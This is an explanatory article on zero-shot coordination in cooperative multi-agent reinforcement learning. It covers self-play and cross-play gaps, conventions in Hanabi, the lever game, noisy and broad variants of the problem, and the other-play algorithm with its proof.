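# Zero-shot coordination and the partners it assumes

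## Cooperative games, training runs and conventions

Zero-shot coordination (ZSC) is a problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent has to cooperate well, at their first meeting, with a partner that took no part in its training. In the strict sense of the term, this partner comes from an independent run of the same algorithm. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the problem and gave the example of self-driving cars from different firms, which meet in new traffic situations every day. Agents can struggle with new partners even in games they play almost perfectly with the partners from their own training.

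### The cooperative game

Most research on the problem uses a mathematical model called the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Informally, it is a team game in which all agents receive the same reward, so none can gain at another's expense. Each agent sees only part of the situation and chooses its actions alone. The definition in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) generalises an older model for a single decision-maker, and the two are the same when there is only one agent.

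In the version of Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, a Dec-POMDP has these parts:

- a set of agents, numbered 1 to N;
- a set of states, with probabilities for the state in which the game starts;
- a set of actions for each agent (a joint action *a* contains one action from every agent);
- a set of observations for each agent, with probabilities for what each one sees, given the current state and the last joint action;
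- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′, given the state *s* and the joint action *a*;
- a reward R(s, a), a single number for the whole team;
- a horizon T, the last time step.

At each step every agent receives its observation and picks an action, the team collects the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. An agent's history is the sequence of its own observations and actions so far. Its policy is a rule that gives, for each history it may have seen, the probability of each action. A joint policy π holds one such rule for each agent. The expected return J(π) is the total reward that the team collects on average when its members follow π:

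J(π) = E[R₀ + R₁ + … + R_T]

Many papers also multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, which changes nothing in what follows.

The agents cannot communicate outside the game. Each agent's choice depends only on its own history, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. Agent 1's information can reach agent 2 only through moves whose effects agent 2 observes, and it helps only if agent 2's policy responds to those moves in the right way.

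### Self-play

In this setting, a learning algorithm takes a game as input and outputs a joint policy, which may differ from run to run. The usual algorithm is self-play, in which one program controls all the agents, plays the game repeatedly, and adjusts their policies to raise J(π). Researchers then score the agents with the same partners they had in training.

Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains why it suits two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game may have several equilibria, but they are interchangeable, so a player loses nothing by playing its part of one while the opponent plays its part of another. In cooperative games, the equilibria may not be interchangeable, so players can do worse if they follow different ones.

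Treutlein and colleagues give the example of robots that must avoid a collision. Suppose two robots meet head-on. If both swerve left or both swerve right, they pass each other and earn +1. If they choose differently, they crash and earn −1. These rewards come from a game with the same structure in Muglich, Forkel and colleagues' *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025). The joint policies "both left" and "both right" each reach the best possible return of 1, and nothing in the game favours either.

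Chance determines which one a run ends in. If one robot swerves left with probability p, the other earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average by swerving left, and 1 − 2p by swerving right. Left is therefore the better reply when p is above one half, and right when it is below. Training starts from random network weights and random trial moves, so p starts slightly above or below one half. The second robot learns to favour the same side as the first, which strengthens the first robot's preference, until both always swerve to that side. The random events are determined by the random seed, a number that the program receives at the start, so two runs of the same program with different seeds can end in different but equally good joint policies.

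### Cross-play

The difference between the runs stays invisible until somebody mixes them. Cross-play means scoring agents from separate training runs when they play with each other. For two agents and two joint policies π₁ and π₂, the cross-play score is

XP(π₁, π₂) = ½ [ J(π₁¹, π₂²) + J(π₂¹, π₁²) ]

The subscript gives the training run and the superscript gives the agent's place in the game (it is not a power). The first term pairs agent 1 from the first run with agent 2 from the second, and the second term swaps the runs. The formula averages the two because the places may differ, as in a card game where one player moves first. With more than two agents, the score averages over all the ways of filling each place from a different run.

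Researchers usually train a whole set of runs and collect the results in a cross-play matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the return of agent 1 from run i with agent 2 from run j. Here is the matrix for four runs of the robot game, three of which happened to end in "left":

| | Run A (left) | Run B (left) | Run C (left) | Run D (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A (left) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
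| Run B (left) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Run C (left) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Run D (right) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, whose mean is 1. The other twelve entries are cross-play scores. Six of them are 1 and six are −1, so their mean is 0. The self-play–cross-play gap is the difference between the two means, which is 1 here.

The loss can be larger than the game requires. Treutlein and colleagues also allow their robots to slow down, and a payoff table in Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, fits that case. Both agents earn 2 if they both take the first action or both take the second, −2 if one takes the first and the other the second, and 1 if at least one takes the third. The best self-play policies never use the third action. Across a large population of such policies, the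 average cross-play return is 0, while agents that always took the cautious third action would earn 1 with any partner.

"Left" and "right" are conventions. A convention is a way of acting or signalling that works only because the partner follows it too, and that could have been different. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, and *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) follows him. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) defines a convention as a set of policies that achieve a high return with one another. Its method finds these sets by grouping policies with similar rows in the cross-play matrix, which would separate run D from the rest in the table above. The sets may overlap, because an adaptive policy can follow more than one convention, just as some people speak two languages. Conventions can also differ in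 quality.

On the usual reading, a small gap means that agents coordinate as well with unseen partners as with familiar ones, and a large gap means that they rely too heavily on arbitrary conventions from training (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026, *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*). A large gap is more informative, though Fukushima and Puphal point out that a drop in score shows only that a convention existed, not what it was or where in the game it operated. A small gap does not guarantee good coordination, since robots that swerve at random have a gap of zero and a return of zero. Forkel and colleagues found a similar case in Yokai, another cooperative test game, where the gap closed only once they had pushed the agents so far towards random behaviour in training that the agents could no longer learn the game effectively. The gap would also be zero if all four runs in the table had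 ended in "left", because every entry would be 1, but each robot would still crash into a stranger that swerves right.

### Labels and symmetries

The robots have trouble because two of their options differ only in name. A label is a name or number that is attached to an action, observation or state but has no effect on how the game works. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game in which two players must pick the same card from five cards of different colours, without talking. One training run may settle on "always pick green" and another on "always pick purple".

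Exchanging green and purple everywhere, both in what the players see and in what they can choose, leaves the game unchanged, with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. A relabelling like this, which preserves a game's dynamics and rewards, is a symmetry. This one turns the policy that picks green into the policy that picks purple, and the two have the same return in self-play. Self-play selects policies only by their return, so it can end with either. If each run is equally likely to settle on any of the five colours, agents from two separate runs will match one time in five.

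If matching on green gave a reward of 2, colour would no longer be just a label. The rewards would favour green in every run, and swapping the colours would change them.

### Hanabi

Much of the evidence on zero-shot coordination comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game that Bard and colleagues proposed as a test for AI in 2019. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards facing outwards and sees their partner's hand but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5.

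The players take turns, and on each turn a player does one of three things:

- *Give a hint.* The player names a colour or a rank that occurs in the partner's hand and points out all the cards there that have it. This costs one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- *Discard a card.* This recovers one token, and the player draws a new card. It is not possible while the team has all eight tokens.
- *Play a card.* If it is the next one needed in its colour, it goes on the stack, and a completed stack brings back a token. If not, the card is lost and so is one of the team's three lives. Either way the player draws a replacement.

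The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck has run out and each player has had one more turn. Every card on a stack is worth one point, for a maximum of 25. Some deals make 25 impossible, so even a perfect team would average slightly less.

Hints are too scarce to identify every useful card. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, while it has 25 cards to play, each with a colour and a rank. Good players therefore use hints to convey more than their literal meaning. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. A hint that a card is green reveals its colour, whoever gives the hint and for whatever reason. If the partners have also agreed to name a card's colour only when it is playable, the hint also means "play this". That second meaning is a convention, and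 it holds only between partners who share it.

Fukushima and Puphal measured how much such meanings help human players. For 9,017 plays in 425 games from an online platform, they computed the exact probability that each play would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The actual failure rate was about 26 percentage points lower than these probabilities implied. Convention may not explain the whole difference, since a partner who tends to hint at playable cards produces the same effect without any agreement. The players also came from a community that publishes and teaches its own system of conventions, so the figure applies to practised play.

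Agents in self-play develop their own conventions, which are often odd. In the 2020 paper, Hu and colleagues describe an agent that hinted at one particular colour to make its partner discard the first card in its hand. An agent from another run of the same method took that hint as an instruction to play its second card. Symmetry explains only part of this mismatch. The five colours can be permuted without changing the game, but playing a card and discarding it have different effects. No relabelling therefore turns "a hint means play" into "a hint means discard", and separate runs can still disagree about which of the two a hint means.

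The gap between agents' scores with their training partners and with strangers can be very large. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, then the leading self-play method for Hanabi. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners (self-play) and 2.52 with one another (cross-play). They differed in network design as well as in seed, which probably widened the gap. Forkel and colleagues later varied only the seed, using a standard training algorithm, and got two-player scores of 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With four players, the same settings gave 24.59 and 0.31. When they raised the entropy coefficient, which controls how strongly training favours randomness in the agents' choices, the two-player scores became 24.48 and 24.45. Cross-play rose by nine points while self-play barely changed, so a high self-play score is almost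 no help in predicting how an agent will do with a stranger.

A difference in scoring affects comparisons between papers. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero, and Hu and colleagues follow this rule in the off-belief learning paper. In much of the earlier research, the team kept the points it had already made. The same was true in the other-play paper's test with human players, where 45% of the games with one agent and 85% of those with the other would have scored zero under the published rules because the team lost all its lives.

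## What the definition says about the partner

A partner from outside an agent's own training could be almost anyone: an agent trained the same way in a separate run, a rival firm's program or a person. No single way of playing suits them all, so a definition of zero-shot coordination has to limit which partners count. Hu and colleagues did this in 2020 by imagining several designers who each build an agent. The agents will have to cooperate in games that the designers do not know yet, and the designers cannot coordinate their agents' strategies beforehand. The problem is to find the learning rule that the designers should all agree to use.

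"Learning rule" is another name for a learning algorithm. The designers choose it before they know the game, so it cannot contain an instruction such as "pull the third lever". Once they know the game, each designer independently trains a full joint policy. As Treutlein and colleagues describe it, each designer then keeps one agent from that policy and discards the rest. The agents they kept play one episode together, which is one complete run of the game.

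This set-up makes six assumptions about the partner:

- *Same algorithm.* The partner's designer used the learning algorithm that everyone agreed on.
- *Separate training.* The designers do not exchange policies, and the agents have never practised together.
- *Same purpose.* The designers chose the algorithm with strangers in mind. The agent therefore has to cooperate only with others optimised for this setting, and not with arbitrary products of self-play.
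- *A commonly known game.* Both sides know the rules and rewards, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.
- *No shared labels.* The designers cannot use names or numbers to refer to the same action, observation or state. "Lever 1" may mean a different lever to each of them.
- *One meeting and no data.* The agents play one episode with policies that training has already fixed, and neither side has any record of how the other behaves.

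The robots in the previous section, which came from separate runs of one self-play program and still crashed into each other, satisfy the first two assumptions. They do not satisfy the third, because nobody choosing an algorithm to coordinate with strangers would pick one that fails to do so.

An agent with a fixed policy can still respond to what its partner did earlier in the episode. The agents cannot start with a shared convention, but Treutlein and colleagues point out that the best policies for this setting often establish one during play.

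In Treutlein and colleagues' interpretation, separate training represents how people reason independently about a coordination problem, and the agreed algorithm represents the general approach they share. Experiments are needed to test whether agents that satisfy the definition also cooperate with people.

### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small game. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they receive its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. When all ten levers have a payoff of 1 and no labels, the players can only pull at random. They match one time in ten, so their expected return is 0.1.

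Strangers can do far better if the payoff of one lever is lowered to 0.9 and the other nine stay at 1.0. The 0.9 lever is the only one of its kind, so both players can find it without a label and earn 0.9 every time by choosing it.

A short calculation confirms that this is the best they can do. Without labels, an algorithm has no means of preferring one 1.0 lever to another, so it must give all nine the same probability. Let p be the total probability that it gives to these nine levers, with 1 − p left for the 0.9 lever. Two agents from this algorithm both go for a 1.0 lever with probability p², and they then match one time in nine. They both pull the 0.9 lever with probability (1 − p)². Their expected return is

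p²/9 + 0.9(1 − p)²

This expression is convex in p, so it is largest at either p = 0 or p = 1. The return is 0.9 at p = 0 and 1/9, or about 0.11, at p = 1. The odd lever would still be the right choice if its reward were any value above 1/9.

Self-play never finds this solution, because a pair that trains together can always earn 1.0 by settling on one of the better levers. When Hu and colleagues ran the game with 30 random seeds, the self-play agents earned 1.0 with their training partners but failed with agents from other runs. Agents trained with other-play, a method that prepares them for partners that have broken the game's symmetries differently, earned 0.9 with both kinds of partner.

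None of this makes the 0.9 lever the right choice with every partner. The expected return of a pull depends on the partner class, the set of agents (with their probabilities) that one may meet:

| Partner | Return from a 1.0 lever | Return from the 0.9 lever |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent from a separate run | 1/9 with any of the nine | 0 |
| Agent that reasons without labels | 0 | 0.9 |
| Agent with the same numbering, which pulls lever 1 | 1.0 with lever 1, 0 with the others | 0 |

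The last row assumes that lever 1 is one of the nine that pay 1.0. The row also shows why the definition needs the assumption about labels. The designers could agree in advance to "pull the lowest-numbered lever among the best ones", since this rule doesn't depend on knowing the game. The rule earns 1.0 if the designers share a numbering, but if each has numbered the levers independently, the two agents pick the same lever only one time in nine.

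An agent may also face a mixture of partners. Suppose that a share q of them pull the 0.9 lever and the rest each pull a random 1.0 lever. Pulling the 0.9 lever then earns 0.9q on average, and pulling any particular 1.0 lever earns (1 − q)/9. The 0.9 lever is better when

0.9q > (1 − q)/9, which means q > 1/9.1 ≈ 0.11

A designer who expects one partner in eight to reason without labels should therefore choose the 0.9 lever. The threshold is low because the self-play partners are so hard to match that giving up on them loses little. If the others were all known to pull lever 1, the condition would become 0.9q > 1 − q, and q would have to exceed about 0.53. The choice depends on how predictable the other partners are, as well as how many of them there are.

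### Ad hoc teamwork, human data and focal points

Research on cooperation with strangers is older than the 2020 definition. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged the field to build an agent that can work well with teammates it does not know. They called the problem ad hoc teamwork and compared it to a pick-up game of football, in which a good player quickly works out how to fit in.

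Their proposed test requires the tester to specify the partner class, as a pool of possible teammates, along with a type of task. The tester repeatedly draws a task of that type and a team from the pool that can do it to a minimum standard, then removes one member at random. Each of two candidate agents takes the vacant place in turn, and the one with the higher total score is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool and type of task. The candidates know the pool but not which members they will meet. The pool may be infinite, in which case it amounts to a limit on what teammates can be like, such as a top speed of 2 metres per second.

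The teammates in the pool need not be good at working with strangers, or even know that they are in a team. In one of Stone and colleagues' examples, a "teacher" and a "learner" take turns pulling the arms of a three-armed gambling machine. The learner cannot pull the best arm, and always chooses whichever of the other two has paid more on average so far. The teacher knows all the payoffs, and can either pull the best arm itself or pull a worse one to show the learner what that arm pays. The learner cannot be improved, because somebody else programmed it.

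In zero-shot coordination, the designers can influence the partner because they choose the algorithm for both sides. Treutlein and colleagues illustrate this with the lever game. An ad hoc agent that trains against a population of self-play agents learns to choose at random among the 1.0 levers. This is a best response, the policy that earns the most given the partners' behaviour, but it earns only 1/9. Designers who can change both agents at once can make both choose the 0.9 lever, but an agent designed this way earns nothing if it meets one of those self-play agents.

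Another solution would be to use data on the partner's behaviour. Hu and colleagues mention methods that use a little observed play to steer self-play towards a group's existing convention, and others that train an agent to play well with a model of human players. If designers could predict people accurately, they would only need a best response to the predictions. The 2020 definition rules out such data in order to find principles that apply to games for which no play has been observed.

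The definition also rules out much of what people use when they have no data. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where you would go to meet a friend you had lost in New York City and could not contact. People look for a focal point, an option that stands out to both of them. A famous place can stand out because of what both friends know about the city, although any other place would work equally well for meeting. Hu and colleagues describe zero-shot coordination as a special case of this problem in which the players share no such outside knowledge. Only the structure of the game can make an option stand out, as the payoff does for the 0.9 lever. If one of the 1.0 levers were painted red, two people might well both choose it and earn 1.0, but the definition treats the paint as a label, which the agents may not use.

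A related task in game theory is equilibrium selection, the choice among several stable ways to play a game. Treutlein and colleagues note that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had published a general solution by 1988, and that it too does not depend on how the options are named. But computing it for large games is not feasible, and researchers on zero-shot coordination want algorithms that work at that scale.

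### When the two sides know different games

Hanabi's rules are published, so it is reasonable to assume that everyone knows the game. In *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) argue that this assumption rarely holds elsewhere. When designers train their agents in simulators, common knowledge of the game requires them all to use exactly the same simulator, which is hard to arrange among parties who do not know one another. For instance, rescue robots from several manufacturers may arrive at an earthquake site with different sensors and understandings of the situation.

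In this version of the problem, a true game E* is drawn from a distribution of possible games. Each agent then receives its own distorted copy of E*, drawn from a noise model that gives the probability of each distortion. The agents act in the true game and receive its rewards. They know the distribution of games and the noise models, but not the true game or their partner's copy.

Suppose the true rewards for three levers, from left to right, are 7, 6 and 3. One agent's copy shows 6.5, 7.2 and 3.1, and the other's shows 7.4, 5.8 and 2.5. If each agent trusts its own copy, the first pulls the middle lever and the second pulls the left one. They fail to coordinate, although pulling either of those levers together would have given them a reward of at least 6.

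Anwar and colleagues show that the noisy problem is an ordinary zero-shot coordination problem in a larger game. Each state of the larger game includes the true game, which is drawn at random at the start and then stays fixed, and the current state of that game. Each agent receives its usual observation and its distorted copy of the true game. Uncertainty about which game the agents are playing becomes uncertainty about the state, which a Dec-POMDP already allows for. All the agents know the rules of the larger game, so existing algorithms apply to it.

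The experiments tested the idea in four small environments. The simplest was a game with three levers, with payoffs that varied around a mean of 5 and a 2-point penalty for a mismatch. A repeated version lasted 16 rounds and let each agent see its partner's last move. In the other two, agents moved around a grid. In one, they had to meet at mines of uncertain value without knowing how fast their partner could move. In the other, they had to coordinate their positions without knowing exactly how far their partner could see.

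Agents trained through self-play coordinated well with themselves but generally poorly with others. Agents trained on the noisy problem with a fixed noise model coordinated well with partners whose copies of the problem were equally noisy. When the noise levels differed, the pair did only as well as if both agents had the noisier copy.

Anwar and colleagues then varied the noise models during training. In the repeated lever game, an agent with a perfect copy and one with a very noisy copy now did about as well together as two agents with perfect copies, because the agent with the noisy copy could watch its partner's moves and follow them. In the single-round game, this training made little difference because the agents had no chance to learn from each other.

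This benefit depends on the partner having had the same training. When only one of the two agents had trained with varied noise, the pair did little better than two agents that had trained with fixed noise. The method therefore relaxes the assumption of a commonly known game, but it still relies on a shared algorithm and some common knowledge about the distribution of games and the noise models. The need for common knowledge may be less of a problem in practice. In the repeated lever game, agents still coordinated well when they had only a rough idea of each other's noise level, and those trained with fixed noise lost little when their designers assumed that all possible games were equally likely. Coordination got worse as the group grew, and training succeeded with at most five agents.

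### Strict and broad uses of the term

Some researchers still use the term in its original sense. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) allows designers to agree on a learning rule that does not depend on the game, but not to share policies. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) uses "zero-shot coordination" for cooperation with partners from new random seeds of the same algorithm, and "ad-hoc teamplay" for cooperation with agents from other algorithms.

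Many other papers apply the term to any unseen partner. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, say openly that the original problem required partners from the same algorithm, that later research added other algorithms and people, and that they adopt the broader meaning. Apart from a constant factor, their objective is to find the policy π that maximises

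E[XP(π, π*)], with π* drawn from Π_test

XP is the cross-play score, and Π_test is a set of partners that the agent did not meet in training. If all of these partners come from the agent's own algorithm, the task is close to the strict problem. If they can come from any source, it is effectively ad hoc teamwork, as Loo and colleagues acknowledge. The formula is the same in both cases, so a reader has to check which partners a paper included in Π_test before comparing its scores with another paper's.

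*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) counts both independently trained agents and humans as partners. It identifies the central difficulty as the difference between the partners an agent trains with and those it meets in use. Designers have some control over this difference under the strict definition, because their own choice of algorithm produces the partners, but under the broad definition they have to guess who the partners will be.

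Designers usually guess at the partner class by producing a varied pool of partners, then training one agent to do well with them on average. What the pool leaves out can matter more than its size. In the lever game, a pool of self-play agents contains none that pull the 0.9 lever, so the best response is always a 1.0 lever, however large the pool is. If agents that pull the 0.9 lever were added, it would become the best response once they made up more than about 11% of the pool.

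A larger pool can also be harder to learn from. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a 16-round signalling game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions. Bob sees the action and guesses the number. A correct guess earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Either player can opt out for 0 points, and Bob learns the true number after the round. There are 24 ways to match four numbers with four actions one to one. If all are equally likely, Bob's first guess is right one time in four and loses half a point on average, but he can work out Alice's code as the rounds go by.

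Ni and colleagues trained a single Bob with partner pools of different sizes. As the pool grew, it had difficulty adapting and learned one general policy for every partner. Their method sorts the partners into groups, trains a policy for each group and identifies during play which group a new partner resembles. It did about as well as the single Bob with small pools and better with large ones. With such a broad partner class, much of the agent's task is to recognise the convention its partner already follows.

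Usage also varies on whether a zero-shot agent adapts to its partner. *CooT* (2025), a paper on learning to coordinate from a few interactions, reserves "zero-shot" for agents that do not adapt to the interaction, while Jha and colleagues define zero-shot coordination as the ability to adapt to a new partner. Part of the disagreement is about what "adapt" means, since a fixed policy can respond to a partner's moves without further training.

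A partner class can also come from a family of environments. In one of Jha and colleagues' tests, two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points by standing on different green squares. With a fixed layout, one self-play pair may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, while another learns the reverse. Jha and colleagues changed the starting positions and green squares in every episode, but still trained each agent only with itself. They then paired agents from separate runs on the original layout, which had been held out of training. The agents scored 0.931 on a normalised scale, close to the 0.955 of an ideal player that always responds correctly to its partner. This training required no pool of partners, but the partners in the test had learned from the same family of layouts.

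Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, get a similar variety out of a single environment. They train partners with a penalty for entering certain states, which forces them to find other ways to do the task, and then train the main agent with both these partners and copies of itself. In one test, four agents had to reach four different goals, which they could divide among themselves in 24 ways. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 990.0 with familiar partners and 77.4 in cross-play, with partners from other training runs. Agents trained by the new method scored 982.0 and 957.2. Both cross-play scores concern the strict partner class, because the partners were trained with the same method as the agent. The paper also tests its agents with partners from other methods and with people, and uses "zero-shot coordination" for all of these.

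## Other-play: partners who differ only by a relabelling

Hu and colleagues proposed the other-play algorithm in 2020 for the strict version of the problem. In ordinary self-play, an agent practises with a partner that shares all its conventions. In other-play, the program first shuffles that partner's labels at random. The partner class is therefore narrow, containing only agents that follow the same policy but may each have broken the game's symmetries in their own way.

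### Equivalence mappings

The method starts from a set of relabellings, written Φ (the Greek letter phi). Hu and colleagues call its members equivalence mappings, which is another name for the symmetries of the game. A mapping φ in Φ renames the states, the actions and the observations. Each renaming is one-to-one, so no two names merge. The mapping must also meet three conditions, for all states *s* and *s′*, joint actions *a*, observations *o* and agents *i*:

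- *Transitions:* P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a). The renamed action leads from the renamed state to the renamed next state with the same probability as before.
- *Rewards:* R(φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s, a). The renamed action earns the same reward in the renamed state.
- *Observations:* O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a), i) = O(o | s, a, i), where O is the probability that agent *i* observes *o*.

Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves up, down, left or right through a room with a goal in the middle. Flipping the room vertically leaves the task unchanged, as long as "up" and "down" are also swapped. The same is true of flipping it horizontally and swapping "left" and "right", or of doing both. Flipping the room vertically without swapping the actions would break the condition on transitions, because "up" would now move the robot down.

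Treutlein and colleagues also require that a state and its renamed version be equally likely as starting points. If the robot always began in the top left corner, turning the room upside down would move its starting point, so the two tasks would no longer be the same.

A mapping also turns one policy into another. The policy π′ = φ(π) is the one for which

π′(φ(a) | φ(τ)) = π(a | τ)

for every action *a* and every history τ. In the renamed situation, the new policy takes the renamed action with the same probability. Suppose a Hanabi agent hints at green to make its partner discard a card. If φ exchanges green and blue, the relabelled agent hints at blue instead. A rule such as "name the colour of a playable card" comes out unchanged, because the card and the hint change colour together. Researchers call a policy equivariant if every mapping in Φ leaves it unchanged.

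### The other-play objective

Let π¹ and π² be the policies of the two agents in a joint policy π. Self-play looks for the π with the highest return J(π¹, π²). Other-play looks for the π with the highest value of

J_OP(π) = E[J(π¹, φ(π²))], with φ drawn uniformly from Φ

This is the average return when agent 1 meets each relabelled version of agent 2 equally often.

In the earlier game, two robots earn 2 if they choose the same one of the first two actions, −2 if they choose different ones, and 1 if either takes the cautious third action. The set Φ contains one relabelling that changes nothing and one that exchanges the first two actions. A pair that always takes the first action earns 2 in self-play. When φ exchanges the actions for agent 2 only, the pair earns −2, so its other-play value is 0. A pair that always takes the third action earns 1 in both cases. Other-play therefore selects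 the cautious policy, as Forkel and colleagues show.

They also work through a signalling game, in which the relabelling applies to what an agent sees as well as to what it does. Alice sees a cat or a dog, with equal probability. She can send the signal "on" or "off", give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Unless she ends the game, Bob can guess the animal, earning 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong. The best self-play policies use a code, such as "on" for cat and "off" for dog, and earn 10. Swapping "on" and "off" for Bob alone makes him guess wrong every time, so any such code has an other-play value of (10 − 10)/2 = 0, the average over the two labellings. Showing Bob the animal earns 10 − 3 = 7 whatever the signals are called, which is 3 points less than a code earns in self-play.

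### Why it is enough to relabel one player

The formula relabels only agent 2, but two strangers will each have broken the symmetries in their own way. Hu and colleagues prove that the other-play value of π also equals the return when both players are relabelled, with each independently drawing a mapping from Φ uniformly at random and following its relabelled policy for the whole episode.

The proof relies on two facts. One is that relabelling both players in the same way does not change their return. If two robots both exchange "left" and "right", they still pass each other. For any mapping ψ in Φ,

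J(π¹, π²) = J(ψ(π¹), ψ(π²))

The other fact is that applying ψ after each member of Φ gives every member of Φ exactly once. The results are all in Φ because one symmetry followed by another is also a symmetry, and no two are the same because ψ can be undone.

Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that averages of this kind work only if the relabellings form a group, which means that combining or undoing them always gives a relabelling in the same set. With three identical levers, for example, a set containing only "change nothing" and "move every label one lever along" is not a group, because moving the labels twice gives a third mapping that is not in the set.

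With these two facts, the proof takes four steps:

1. Start with J_OP(π), the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all φ in Φ.
2. Apply any mapping ψ to both players. Each term becomes J(ψ(π¹), ψ(φ(π²))), and its value stays the same.
3. Since this is true for every ψ, the average over all ψ in Φ also has the same value.
4. For each fixed ψ, the combination of φ and ψ runs through all of Φ as φ does. It can therefore be replaced with φ, which leaves the average of J(ψ(π¹), φ(π²)) over all ψ and φ.

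The last expression is the return of two players who draw their relabellings independently. Robots that always take the first action earn 2, −2, −2 and 2 in the four combinations of relabellings, which average to 0, the value above.

The result makes the lever game easy to solve. Its mappings are the 9! = 362,880 ways to permute the nine levers that pay 1.0. An agent with a favourite among these levers becomes, in the mixture, an agent that pulls all nine equally often. The other-play value is therefore the return calculated earlier for agents without labels. With p now as the probability of pulling the 0.9 lever, it is

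0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

At p = 0 this is 1/9. It dips to just under 0.1 at p ≈ 0.11, then climbs to its highest value, 0.9, at p = 1. The dip makes p = 0 a local maximum, so a learning algorithm that moves only uphill could stop there if it started too close. Finding the best policy is therefore a separate problem from defining it. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with this game, other-play found the 0.9 lever.

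### The claim about learning rules

Other-play is a learning rule that designers could agree on, so Hu and colleagues also ask whether any designer would have a reason to choose a different one. They define a meta-equilibrium as a choice of learning rule for each agent such that no designer can raise the expected return by switching alone. They claim that if one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too, and that no other meta-equilibrium has a higher return.

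The published proof is short. If a rule selects some policy, it must select each relabelled version of that policy with equal probability, because the versions are indistinguishable without labels. So whatever rules the two designers choose, their agents play mixtures of relabelled policies. The return of two such mixtures is the other-play value of the underlying pair of policies, and other-play picks the pair with the highest value.

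A designer therefore cannot gain by being the only one to switch policies. If agent 1's designer found a policy that earned more than π¹ against the relabelled versions of π², replacing π¹ with it would give a joint policy with a higher other-play value than π. This is impossible because π already has the highest value.

There can be worse meta-equilibria. In the lever game, two designers whose agents each pull a random 1.0 lever are also in a meta-equilibrium. Their agents earn only 1/9 on average, but a designer who switched alone to the 0.9 lever would earn nothing.

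The first of the argument's three premises is the absence of labels. Treutlein and colleagues note that the 2020 paper uses this idea intuitively and never defines it. The proof requires this premise to establish that a rule produces every relabelled version equally often. If designers shared a numbering of the levers, they could do better than other-play.

The designers must also know Φ. Hu and colleagues assume that it comes with the game and leave the search for symmetries to future research. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gives the difficulty of this search as a reason to look for other methods. According to Treutlein and colleagues, finding the symmetries is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their points. Even a complete list may be too long to use,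 because the number of permutations grows factorially with the number of interchangeable features. A designer can also choose a different set of symmetries, as Muglich and colleagues do in *Expected Return Symmetries*.

Finally, the proof assumes a single best policy. The step about switching alone assumes that the partner's agent comes from the same joint policy π. If two incompatible joint policies tie for the highest other-play value, one designer may get the first and the other the second, and Treutlein and colleagues show that this happens.

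### Training with shuffled labels

Other-play requires only a small change to self-play. At the start of each training episode, the program independently draws a mapping from Φ for each agent. It uses each agent's mapping to translate everything that agent observes, and translates the agent's actions back before carrying them out. The team receives its usual reward, and any self-play algorithm can update the policies as it normally would.

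For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues took Φ to be the 120 permutations of the five colours. Suppose in one episode red cards appear as green to Alice's network and as blue to Bob's. If Alice's network outputs "hint green", the program gives a red hint, which Bob's network receives as a blue hint. The hint still identifies the same cards in Bob's hand, so its literal meaning is unchanged.

If Alice's network uses "hint green" to mean "discard your first card", Bob's network receives that hint as green only one time in five. The rest of the time it receives another colour, and this private code fails. Training therefore does not reward the agents for attaching a special meaning to any one colour.

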